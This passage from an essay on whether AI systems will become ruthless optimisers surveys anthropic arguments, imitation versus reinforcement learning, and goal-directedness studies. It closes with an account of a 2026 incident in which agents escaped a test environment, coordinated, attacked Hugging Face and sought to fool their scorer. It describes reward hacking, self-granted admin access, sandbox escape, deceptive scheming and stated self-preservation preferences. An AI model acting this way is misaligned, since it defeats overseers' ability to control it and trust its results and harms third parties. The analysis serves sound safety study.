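Partial successes would also leave witnesses. *Nuclear war anthropics*, an online discussion of the Cold War, starts from a remark by the podcaster Julia Galef. She would have given many of the nuclear near misses about a 25 per cent chance of ending in war, but there were so many that the lack of a war starts to look surprising. (At those odds, ten crises would all pass peacefully only about 6 per cent of the time.) One possible explanation is that only people in histories that avoided war are around to ask. A commenter objects that many nuclear wars would leave survivors, so if that were the explanation, we should expect to be living after one of them. Another replies that fewer people would be left after a war to wonder about it. The objection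 is stronger for omnicidal attacks, because an attempt to kill everyone would be far more likely to kill thousands or millions than to succeed, and the survivors would remember it.

Critics also doubt that the shadow distorts estimates of deadly events. Toby Crisford's post *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses Russian roulette as an example. A player picks at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, then pulls the trigger and survives. Survival is evidence that the player picked the safer gun, because a player who keeps the same gun for a second round survives both rounds in about half of games, while one who switches survives both in about one game in 1,000. The strict shadow view denies this because a dead player could not have noticed anything.

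Thomas develops the argument more fully. He agrees that survivors tend to find fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would suggest. But he points out that long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and that the two effects cancel. A small calculation shows how. Suppose that people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, and that each eruption had a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. Compare an eruption rate of one in two per period with a rate of one in 11:

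- Surviving all 11 periods is about 281 times as likely at the lower rate.
- Given survival, finding exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely at the higher rate.

Dividing 281 by 3.9 gives odds of about 72 to one in favour of the lower rate. The survivors would have calculated the same odds if eruptions were harmless and they had counted them. Ćirković and colleagues are right about what survivors will see at a given rate, but Thomas shows that the survivors need not multiply their count by 5.5.

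He also considers a Martian who studies Earth's history. Her existence never depended on the eruptions, so she can estimate their rate from the number of recorded eruptions without worrying about an anthropic shadow, and she should do so. Someone on Earth with the same geological records has essentially the same evidence and should reach the same answer.

Crisford found one way to defend the anthropic shadow. It requires many inhabited planets, and observers who think of themselves as drawn at random from everyone living at the same point in their planet's history. He sees no good reason for observers to reason this way, though he says he is extremely uncertain. Thomas's argument also depends on a disputed assumption about when people should match their confidence to known chances. The critics seem to me to have the better case, but the argument from the human record barely depends on whether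 they are right. Humanity's survival is evidence that few people made attempts likely to succeed, and a lack of means would be enough to explain that.

### One model in many copies

A dangerous disposition can be distributed differently among AIs than among people, even if it is equally rare in both. If one person in 1,000 has the disposition, a million people will include about 1,000 who have it and 999,000 who don't. If a training process has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a model with the disposition, and the developer runs a million copies of the resulting model, either all of the copies will have it or, far more often, none will.

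The average number of dangerous agents is 1,000 in both cases, but the risks are very different. A dangerous person has to hide from neighbours and find helpers among people who would mostly be horrified, whereas a dangerous model would already have a million potential helpers with the same aim. Hobbes pointed out that people can join together against anyone who threatens them, but that is less reassuring when most of the agents able to resist are copies of the one making the threat.

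Copies can still behave differently, because a disposition may appear only in certain circumstances and the copies will be doing different work. They might also fail to cooperate, for example if each cared only about its own task. Models from several developers would add some variety, but less than the number of models suggests if the developers used similar methods and data. In the earlier formula, ρ is 1 for whatever the copies share, and it may be well above zero across models.

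The same uniformity makes a model easier to examine. If every copy has the same disposition, a developer can learn about all of them by testing one. The developer can put it in thousands of situations, reset it after each, and change one detail at a time to see what affects its behaviour. With humans, a researcher who tested 10,000 people would still know little about whether the next one resembled Eric Harris, and no historian can rerun Hitler's life with a different childhood. A developer who finds a problem can also withhold or retrain the model before any copies are used.

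Repeated tests can be correlated, though, just as people can. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the tests were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of dangerous behaviour at three in 10,000. But if the tests were 500 variations on each of 20 scenarios, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 among tests from the same scenario, each scenario would count as only about two independent tests. The whole set would then count as about 40, and the limit would rise to roughly 7 per cent.

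A low limit might not be low enough either. If the limit is three in 10,000, a model that acts a billion times a day could still behave dangerously 300,000 times a day. The limit also applies only to situations like the ones in the tests. A developer can't safely give a model a real opportunity to take control of a country, and a capable model might recognise a simulated one and behave well for that reason. Human history includes real cases of people gaining control of countries, but there are only a few, and nobody could repeat them.

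## Whether training would give AI the same limits

Besides testing a finished system, we can look at how it was trained. Developers train AI systems in two main ways. In imitation learning, a system learns to predict and reproduce what people do. In reinforcement learning, it tries things out and training strengthens whatever led to a good result, so it can discover methods that nobody showed it. A language model starts with imitation, learning to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, and most models then go through some reinforcement learning. Imitation might carry over people's restraint, but it is much less clear that reinforcement learning would.

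### Copying people

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. They assume that to cause extinction, it would first have to gain total control over humanity and then kill everyone or let everyone die. No human has ever had such control, and very few people would accept extinction if they had it. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so it should do neither.

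This version of the argument from the human record assumes only that the system actually copies people, and makes no claim about intelligence in general. Cohen and Hutter don't extend it to reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term. They consider those agents a real extinction risk, because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than to imitate people.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with their conclusion but not their reasoning. The commenter argued that nobody has gained total control over humanity because nobody has been able to, so we have no data on what someone who could would do. The commenter expected some people to use that ability to rule everyone else. Another commenter replied that a good imitator would share people's declining interest in extra wealth, and that people who seek power usually want praise, which requires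 an audience. The first commenter's objection seems to me to weaken the half of the argument about control much more than the half about extinction. An AI that imitated a tyrant would be terrible to build, but the tyrants in the record wanted living subjects.

A different worry is that a system might predict people well because it contains a planner with aims of its own. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a scenario in 2019 in which such a planner behaves as its developers want during training, because otherwise training would change it, and pursues its own aims afterwards. Most of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter reject involve some part of the system taking control of the rest in this way. They answer that training pushes only towards matching people, so anyone who thinks a hidden planner would survive has to show that every step of the story is plausible. That is a fair demand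 for a pure imitator, because scheming uses computation that could have gone into prediction, and any slip makes the imitation worse. The demand is easier to meet once reinforcement learning begins, because training then favours planning.

Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda also proved a more exact result in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). Their imitator keeps several models of the person it copies, and gives each action the lowest probability that any credible model gives it. Suppose one model gives A a probability of 70 per cent and B 30 per cent, while another gives them 60 and 40. The imitator then chooses A with probability 60 per cent and B with probability 30 per cent, and asks the person what to do in the remaining 10 per cent of cases. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the person in charge throughout, there is a limit on how likely it can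 be with the imitator in charge. It also proves that the requests for help soon become rare.

Ordinary chatbots don't work this way. They also don't copy people in quite the sense that Cohen and Hutter's argument requires, because developers want them to act as AI assistants, and many of the stories people have written about powerful AI show it turning on its makers.

### Byrnes's two routes to ability

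Steven Byrnes agrees that AIs that imitate people are mild by default, since most of the people they copy are mild. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that imitation won't take AI far beyond human ability, and that whatever does will be dangerous.

He starts by asking how an AI could found and run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences. Random actions would practically never achieve this, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. Byrnes thinks that only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI does what a skilled person would do, or it uses consequentialist planning, which means that it searches for actions that would bring about a future it wants. (The term describes a way of deciding, not the ethical theory.)

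Byrnes considers planning ruthless by default because the search selects whatever plan scores best and avoids only what the programmers have penalised. If the objective is to make a person happy, forcibly drugging them may be the most reliable way to achieve it. He says anyone who built planning or reinforcement learning systems before language models became dominant will confirm that those systems behave like this when they work.

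His example about honesty shows how an innocent objective changes. The developers start from the idea that it is bad to lie, but they can only punish the lies they notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lie gains the AI 2 points, that the penalty for a detected lie is 10 points, and that the chance of detection is *q*. The expected score from lying is then

2 − 10*q*.

If *q* is 50 per cent, lying scores −3 on average, and the planner tells the truth. If *q* is 5 per cent, lying scores +1.5, and the planner lies. The break-even point is 20 per cent. A penalty of 100 would move it to 2 per cent, but honesty would still have no value in itself. The planner also searches for ways to reduce *q*, such as deleting a record or steering the conversation towards subjects the developers can't check. The penalty for lying has become a penalty for being caught, although nobody wanted a deceptive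 system. An AI that objected to lying itself would lose the 10 points every time it lied, whatever the chance of detection.

The example assumes that the AI calculates whether to lie. If the developers caught nearly every lie during training, it might instead develop a habit of honesty. One reader of the dialogue similarly argued that secretly trying to break rules could score worse than following them if opportunities are rare and punishments heavy. Byrnes replied that a sufficiently capable system will be able to consider what its overseers are looking for.

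Byrnes argues that there is a limit to what a model can learn by imitation. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Since 30,000 BCE, humans have invented writing, science and industry without any outside teacher, and he doubts that today's models would make comparable progress. He thinks a model that read the diaries of 1,000 people learning a branch of mathematics would learn the mathematics and all the usual misconceptions, but not the general process by which people make sense of something new.

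Good notes wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a long succession of clever people tried to invent linear algebra, each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next. None would have time to absorb the existing ideas well enough to add to them. Byrnes concludes that the models in the box would have to keep updating their weights, the numbers that store what they have learned, and would need some way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate. They would therefore need a test of success, which amounts to an objective, and over the centuries learning from that objective would far outweigh everything they had learned from people.

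Byrnes therefore sees only two possibilities. Language models may keep relying on imitation, in which case they will never become superintelligent and somebody will eventually build a different kind of AI that plans. Or somebody will find a way to make language models plan. He expects a different kind of AI, but thinks that either path leads to ruthless AI unless researchers first learn how to prevent it.

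Several readers asked Byrnes how he knew that imitation and planning were the only ways to reach superintelligence. He said that if there were another plausible way, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. But as one reader pointed out, people also learn a lot by noticing things that surprise them, which is neither imitating nor pursuing a goal.

### What today's models owe to reinforcement learning

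Byrnes's explanation for the mildness of current models depends on the claim that their abilities come almost entirely from imitation. He cites several papers from 2025, including one in which Yang Yue and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The retrained models did better with one attempt at each problem. With enough attempts, though, the original models solved more, which suggests that the extra training had mostly made correct answers more frequent.

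Another reader objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of training, so papers like these may soon be out of date. Developers rarely publish how much of their training is imitation and how much is reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2025 that training its V3.2 model after the imitation stage took more than 10 per cent as much computing power as that stage. Earlier that year, xAI had indicated that reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model took about as much computing power as imitation.

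Byrnes answered that the share of computing power is the wrong measure. Marking an answer right or wrong gives a model at most one bit of information, even if the model wrote 10,000 words to reach that answer. Learning to predict 10,000 words of human text gives it a correction at every word. So a developer could use half of its computing power for reinforcement learning and still get nearly all of the model's knowledge from people. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, likewise says that models acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text, since learning it from people's reactions would take far too long.

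This argument is good for knowledge but weaker for goals. Someone who has spent years learning to drive needs only one bit of information to turn left instead of right. Similarly, pointing a model's existing abilities at a new aim might take far less training than building them did.

Byrnes has said what would make him doubt his view. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a system using only this kind of reinforcement learning, with no imitation, and the system wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model stayed mild after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language. He might be confused if mild models began to produce results that their original versions would practically never have reached in any number of attempts.

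### Evolution as a precedent

Like training, evolution favours whatever works, and it produced planners who mostly love their children and keep their promises. Perhaps AI training would do the same. A reader who pressed Byrnes on this pointed out that people are good at reading one another, so someone who only pretended to care about their friends would end up with fewer close ones. Developers can watch and test an AI much more closely than people can watch each other, so the pressure towards real decency might be stronger on AI than it was on our ancestors.

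Byrnes replies that evolution selected among variations of the brain's reward system over millions of years, and each person then learns under the one they were born with. AI developers, by contrast, normally write the reward function (the rule that scores an AI's behaviour) themselves, and training adjusts the AI to score well under it. This process doesn't include a search for reward functions that would make an AI kind.

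Byrnes also has to explain why evolution produced kindness at all. A clever person who cared only about having many grandchildren could do everything a loving parent does that serves that goal, and nothing else. He suggests that evolution had no way to build such an abstract desire into a brain, and that people aren't good enough at long-term planning to benefit from it. He doesn't expect either limit to apply to advanced AI. He also doesn't think pretence is difficult, since people easily switch between discussing the plot of a television series and discussing its actors. He says that people find lying emotionally tiring, but that an AI without those emotions wouldn't have that problem.

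Byrnes's contrast between evolution and AI training seems a little too sharp. Developers also search over designs, because they compare reward functions and training methods and drop the ones that produce unpleasant systems. But their search runs for far fewer rounds than evolution did, and it can only select for what they observe. The second limit is serious. Byrnes expects that if developers found a way to detect scheming and trained against the detector, they would get an AI that was better at hiding its thoughts.

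### A planner built on imitation

An AI that first learned to imitate people could also keep its human-like goals when it later learned to plan. One commenter on Byrnes's dialogue gave this better than even odds. Developers already train language models to have a decent character, and they could keep doing so while the models learned from experience. The models might also interpret new experiences in light of the values they already had, as people often do.

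Byrnes expects the human influence to fade. If the original training on human writing counts as one unit, and every later year adds one unit of learning from results, the human part is 1 per cent of the total after 99 years. But if character training made up a fifth of each year's addition, the part based on human values would never fall below 20 per cent. Byrnes and the commenter disagree mainly about whether developers could maintain such a share and whether it would be enough. Character training has the same weakness as punishing lies, since it can only reward what looks like good character to the people in charge.

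Developers often try to keep a model close to its human starting point by penalising it during reinforcement learning for behaving differently from the original imitator. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, explain how this can fail. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor isn't sure what a person would do, so it gives a small probability to strange actions that no trusted person would take. Reinforcement learning can then seek out those actions. If the imitator gives an action a probability of *p*, the penalty for always taking it is

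log₂(1/*p*) bits.

Raising an action's probability from one in a million to certainty makes a difference of only about 20 bits. If the developers tolerate that much difference over a whole task, the model can take the action every time.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the rule in their title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Under the new rule, the model would be compared with an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, like the one that uses the lowest credible probability. Such an imitator can give an action a probability of exactly zero, which makes the penalty infinite. Cohen and Hutter are about as confident as anyone that pure imitation is safe, but even they don't expect that safety to survive reinforcement learning automatically.

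### Designing social drives into AI

Byrnes doesn't think planning has to be ruthless, since people plan and most of them aren't ruthless. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he supposes that someone has worked out how the human brain produces intelligence and built an AI on the same principles. The programmers would be free to choose its reward function.

Byrnes would not give an AI the human pleasure in an enemy's suffering or in picking fights, but he would give it versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy alone would not be enough, because an AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He hopes Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AI take pride in being honest, being helpful and respecting what people want.

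Programmers would have to find or create concepts for human emotions inside the AI and make sure it used them when reasoning about people. The AI could start to develop sympathy by watching videos. It would also need conversations in which people reacted to what it did in order to care about approval. Programmers could choose whose approval mattered to it.

This could go wrong in many ways. The AI might care as little about people as people care about bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Its sympathy might also be so strong that it gradually overrode everything else. Byrnes was long unsure whether honesty depends on some chance of getting caught. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed, but an AI much more powerful than people might know that nobody could ever catch it. However, he also notices that he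 worries about being caught by people who wouldn't mind the lie, and that he readily says true things that annoy his listeners. He concludes that pride in honesty can survive without any fear of getting caught, but only if it develops in a certain way.

He has most hope for pride that grows out of something the AI already likes. Somebody who loves wine may come to admire other wine lovers, and then to take pride in being a connoisseur. Similarly, an AI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in telling people the truth. He thinks an AI that mainly wanted approval from particular people would be more likely to learn to seem honest.

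Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", which would study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it found. This is his favourite plan, but he writes "I hate it and expect it to fail", and says the alternatives seem worse. The plan relies on human psychology working roughly as he thinks it does. People also acquire their social feelings in a human body, among other people, and at human speed, and Byrnes isn't sure an AI could do without those conditions.

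### Whether hard tasks select for persistence

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky reach a similar conclusion to Byrnes by looking at the work people will want AI to do. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider several medical problems. An AI might find a cure for Alzheimer's disease without much initiative, if a simple drug turned out to work. Curing cancer seems more likely to require an AI with a deep understanding of biology. To cure ageing, they think, an AI would have to be persistent and strategic, work out what it needed to know, and run its own experiments. Companies will keep training AI to solve harder problems, so they will select for systems that persist.

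A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a task contains a number of obstacles, and a system has a fixed probability of giving up or getting sidetracked at each one. The table shows how often three systems would finish the task.

| Obstacles in the task | Persists 90% of the time | Persists 99% of the time | Persists 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
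| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% |

On short tasks, training would barely distinguish between the two most persistent systems, but on a task with 1,000 obstacles, the most persistent would succeed thousands of times as often as the second.

Soares and Yudkowsky add that the AI may end up persistently pursuing the wrong thing. Our ancestors had more surviving children if they were determined to get hot meals and attractive mates, so people evolved those desires instead of a single desire for descendants. Acting on those desires produced descendants for a very long time, until people became clever enough to invent birth control.

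But persistence on a task is only part of what makes an extreme optimiser. The smallpox campaign persisted through many obstacles and still stopped once the disease was eradicated. Selecting for systems that finish long tasks should make them search thoroughly for means, but it doesn't obviously give them a goal without an upper limit or make them indifferent to everything else.

Trial-and-error training might even weed out fanatical maximisers, because fanaticism helps only an agent that wins completely. Imagine an AI that runs a red paint factory and gets credit for its output. It might improve its score by doing some minor harm that nobody notices. If it injured workers or did anything worse, the owners would shut it down, unless it could defeat everyone who might try. Training improves a system gradually, so to get from petty cheating to world conquest, the AI would have to pass through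 a wide range of strategies that would get it deleted. After many rounds of this, an AI is more likely to have a plain aversion to killing people than an aversion with an exception for killing everyone.

Fanatical systems would also tend to reveal themselves. If the owners decided to switch to blue paint, a moderate system would go along with the change. But a system that cared only about the amount of red paint in the universe would lose almost everything it valued, so it would resist even if its chances of success were tiny, and the owners would probably catch it.

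This reasoning assumes that AI improves slowly, that taking over the world is hard, and that whoever trains the AI punishes harmful behaviour. An army or an unscrupulous company might reward it instead. The reasoning is also better at ruling out reckless fanatics than patient ones. An AI that expected its goal to survive the next round of training could behave well and wait. Deleting the systems that misbehaved would then favour those that hid their goals.

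Katja Grace grants that there are pressures towards goal-directedness but asks how strong they are. A rock is not goal-directed enough to cause a disaster, and a perfect maximiser might be. The dangerous level is somewhere between them, and the pressure on AI systems may or may not push them that far within a given time. Nobody has measured that level or the strength of the pressure. The table suggests that the pressure will grow as companies ask for longer projects, but it doesn't show how much goal-directedness would be dangerous.

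### Clean and messy goals

Many arguments that AI could be ruthless treat a mind's goals as separate from its ability to pursue them, so that training could change the goals without affecting the ability. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness. When goal-directedness is messy, behaviour comes from a mix of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are skills. He suspects that humans are somewhere in between. People can work out how to do a task they have never seen before, but they also grab a cookie because they happened to walk past the jar.

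Carlsmith thinks that having to adapt to many situations favours explicit planning, while having to act quickly in familiar ones favours habits. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through every trade, but those instincts may fail in another market. People disagree about AI partly because they have different jobs in mind. Soares, Yudkowsky and Byrnes think about curing ageing and inventing new sciences, for which nobody has suitable habits. People who expect mild systems often think about chatbots answering questions.

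Heylighen, who works at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues that intelligence has to be messy. Living things must constantly maintain themselves, so evolution gave them many separate drives, including those for survival and dominance. Language models don't maintain themselves and get their goals from users, so he sees no reason for them to want power. The models also learn values and facts from the same texts. If a user asks a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it won't suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training texts makes that a plausible next step, except perhaps discussions of Bostrom's example.

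His main argument against single-goal maximisers is that they would have too much to consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly

30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. The real world offers far more possibilities than a chessboard. To eliminate every possible obstacle to making paperclips, an AI would have to prepare for hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots and so on without end. People and language models cope by attending only to what seems relevant, and Heylighen thinks that they need many different values to judge relevance. An agent with one goal would have thrown those values away.

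This rules out a perfect maximiser, but a single-minded agent doesn't have to be perfect. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades while examining a tiny fraction of the possible games, and they have no aim except winning. Heylighen notes that rules of thumb for one kind of problem often don't work for another. But an AI that had first learned from human writing could use people's sense of what is relevant without sharing their values, much as a con artist understands kindness well enough to exploit it. It also wouldn't need a survival instinct to protect itself, as Omohundro argued using the example of a chess-playing robot.

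Heylighen warns that forcing a language model to maximise a single measure would encourage reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure without doing what its designers wanted. He considers this a bad way to build AI and expects sensible developers to avoid it. Byrnes expects developers to move towards it, because he thinks only planning can produce the most valuable results.

Whether human values would survive such a change may depend on how closely they are tied to an AI's skills. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred is indifferent to animals and enjoys the work. Fred would probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion would keep getting in his way. If an AI resembled Bob, developers couldn't train it to pursue a new goal and expect the same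 performance. However, many people are very good at work they dislike, including spies inside governments they despise, and AI may differ from people in this respect. Carlsmith also warns that messy goals don't make an agent safe, since humans have them and still seek power.

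## Single-minded behaviour observed in AI systems

An extreme optimiser has a narrow goal, is never satisfied with its progress, and searches hard for ways to achieve the goal. Researchers can test existing AI systems for these three properties, but no experiment so far has measured all three together, and most published experiments used language models from 2025 or earlier. The fullest evidence about more recent systems comes from an accident in July 2026.

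### Systematic and random errors

If an AI system steadily pursued the wrong goal, its mistakes should mostly be in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The team includes researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. One of them is Sohl-Dickstein, whose 2023 ranking exercise suggested the idea.

The researchers gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

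error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. The share of the error that comes from variance, which the paper calls error-incoherence, is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three models each answer three times:

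| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 100, 110, 120 | 100 | 66.7 | 0.4 |
| 90, 100, 110 | 0 | 66.7 | 1 |

The study adapted this calculation to multiple-choice questions and software tests. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on questions about science, general knowledge and AI risk, and on repairing faulty software. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that were random.

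Harder questions take longer, which could explain why errors were more random in longer attempts. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were right about as often as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more random. The effect of model size depended on the difficulty of the question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were just as random or more so. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

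The paper predicts that future AI failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That may be too much to conclude from error-incoherence, the random share of total error, because the ratio alone doesn't show how much systematic error remains or how harmful it is. For example, if a better model cuts total error from 10 to 2 while error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.7, systematic error falls from 5 to 0.6 and random error falls from 5 to 1.4.

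The experimenters also decided which answers counted as right, and a model that gets a chemistry question wrong hasn't revealed a goal of its own. The experiment measures consistency, which an extreme optimiser needs, but it doesn't directly measure any of the three properties. For example, a broken thermostat that always heats the room to 30 degrees would score 0 because it is perfectly consistent.

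### Stated preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, seem to have found the opposite. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They gave 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences by looking for cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. Someone with those preferences cannot rank the three. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1 per cent, and larger models also expressed more definite preferences. The researchers conclude that language models have real value systems. They found some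 of the values disturbing, including cases in which a model placed its own existence above human well-being.

An agent can rank outcomes consistently and still care about many things. The person who divided 100 hours among work, friends and music would pass this test as easily as a paperclip maximiser, so the experiment doesn't measure narrowness. It doesn't measure open-ended wanting or search either. The models also had to answer "A" or "B", so they couldn't reply that they didn't care. What the models ranked highly matters more for safety than how consistently they ranked it, but stating a preference for one's own survival is very different from acting on it.

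The two papers can both be right. Mazeika and colleagues repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and combined the answers. They then estimated an average value for each outcome, with some random variation around it. Say that outcome X is worth 1 unit more than outcome Y on average, and that the value of each varies with a standard deviation of 1. The model chooses X with probability

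Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76,

where Φ gives the area under a bell curve up to a certain point. On average the model clearly ranks X above Y, yet about one choice in four goes the other way. If a long job depended on 20 independent choices like this, the model would follow its own ranking throughout only 0.4 per cent of the time. Averaging the answers reveals the orderly preferences, and watching single attempts at long tasks reveals the disorder. People can likewise know exactly what they want from a holiday and still book the wrong week.

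### Effort and balance

The search for means is closer to what Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to measure. A model can do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. They separated the two by testing the necessary skills one at a time, working out how well the model would do if it used them fully, and comparing that with what it did:

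goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its skills allow − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, so a random pair would average 15 centimetres. The model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so a careful builder would take several. If a model could measure well enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres but its towers averaged 16, it would score (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5.

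Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height. In some, a fifth of the model's actions went wrong at random, and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. In a typical failure, a model measured a block carefully when that was the whole task but took far fewer measurements when it was the first step of a larger one. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

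These models were poor candidates for extreme optimisers because they pursued their goal only weakly. The result is little evidence of how narrow a model's goals are, since the only goal came from the instructions. It also excludes the most relevant systems, which are models that reason at length before answering. Everitt and colleagues tried such models, but they often invented the results of their own actions, which made systematic testing difficult.

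BioBlue, a benchmark that Roland Pihlakas and colleagues published in 2025, comes closest to testing the other two properties. They put language models in charge of simple simulations described in text. In some, the model had to keep one or more quantities near a target, as a body does with temperature and water. In others, it had to harvest a resource without exhausting it, or balance two goods that each had diminishing returns. The models often did well at first, but in some runs they later began to increase a quantity without limit or to pursue one objective and neglect the rest, and they seldom recovered.

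This looks like a small-scale failure of satiation, because the models had instructions describing how much was enough and followed them for a while before they stopped complying. But the models may simply have been repeating a pattern. Everitt and colleagues warn that language models can get stuck in a loop when a task requires the same output again and again, and this repetition can look like determination. A model that has just increased a number ten times may increase it an eleventh time because that continues the pattern. The damage to someone relying on the system would be the same under either explanation, but the difference matters a lot for predicting what the system would do with more power, because an agent stuck in a loop wouldn't look for new ways to reach a goal or resist correction.

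### Cheating on tests

Searching thoroughly for ways to achieve a goal becomes a problem when the search finds ways that nobody wanted. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the 2026 accident that every current leading language model engages in reward hacking.

The report gives examples from training. One agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original and copied it. It received a reward for the result, which made such behaviour more likely in future. Another agent had to give a post on a test website a particular time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator access to the machine and changed the time.

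OpenAI reviewed the training runs of the model mainly responsible for the accident and found that cheating and probing of forbidden systems had become more common as training went on. Most of the cheating was mundane, such as looking up answers on public websites. OpenAI adds that developers often want models to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what to punish.

Cheating also makes a model's ability harder to measure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 it reported that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose a model completes 45 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 15 and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 60 per cent if cheating counts as success and 45 per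 cent if it counts as failure, so the counting rule determines whether the model reaches METR's 50 per cent threshold.

METR has also collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such behaviour is therefore not confined to one accident, but its rate can't be calculated from these incidents because nobody knows how many runs were harmless.

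### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. The test, ExploitGym, ran in an environment that OpenAI intended to be closed, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Agents escaped the environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. Although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared system and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Hugging Face cut off their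 access on 13 July, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents a week later.

Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so size probably doesn't explain its role. It isn't clear which model was more prone to this behaviour because OpenAI has not published how many copies of each it launched.

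The investigators could read the agents' chains of thought, the working text a model writes before it acts. Words such as "believed" and "hoped" are shorthand here for what that text contained. Many agents had tasks that appeared impossible. Within hours they worked out how to produce the answer that proved success, but they believed an automated scorer would read their records and reject an answer obtained improperly. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped that material at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked.

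An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found these motives, with many agents having several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the scorer | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared tools or access | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment from another agent | 25 |
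| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

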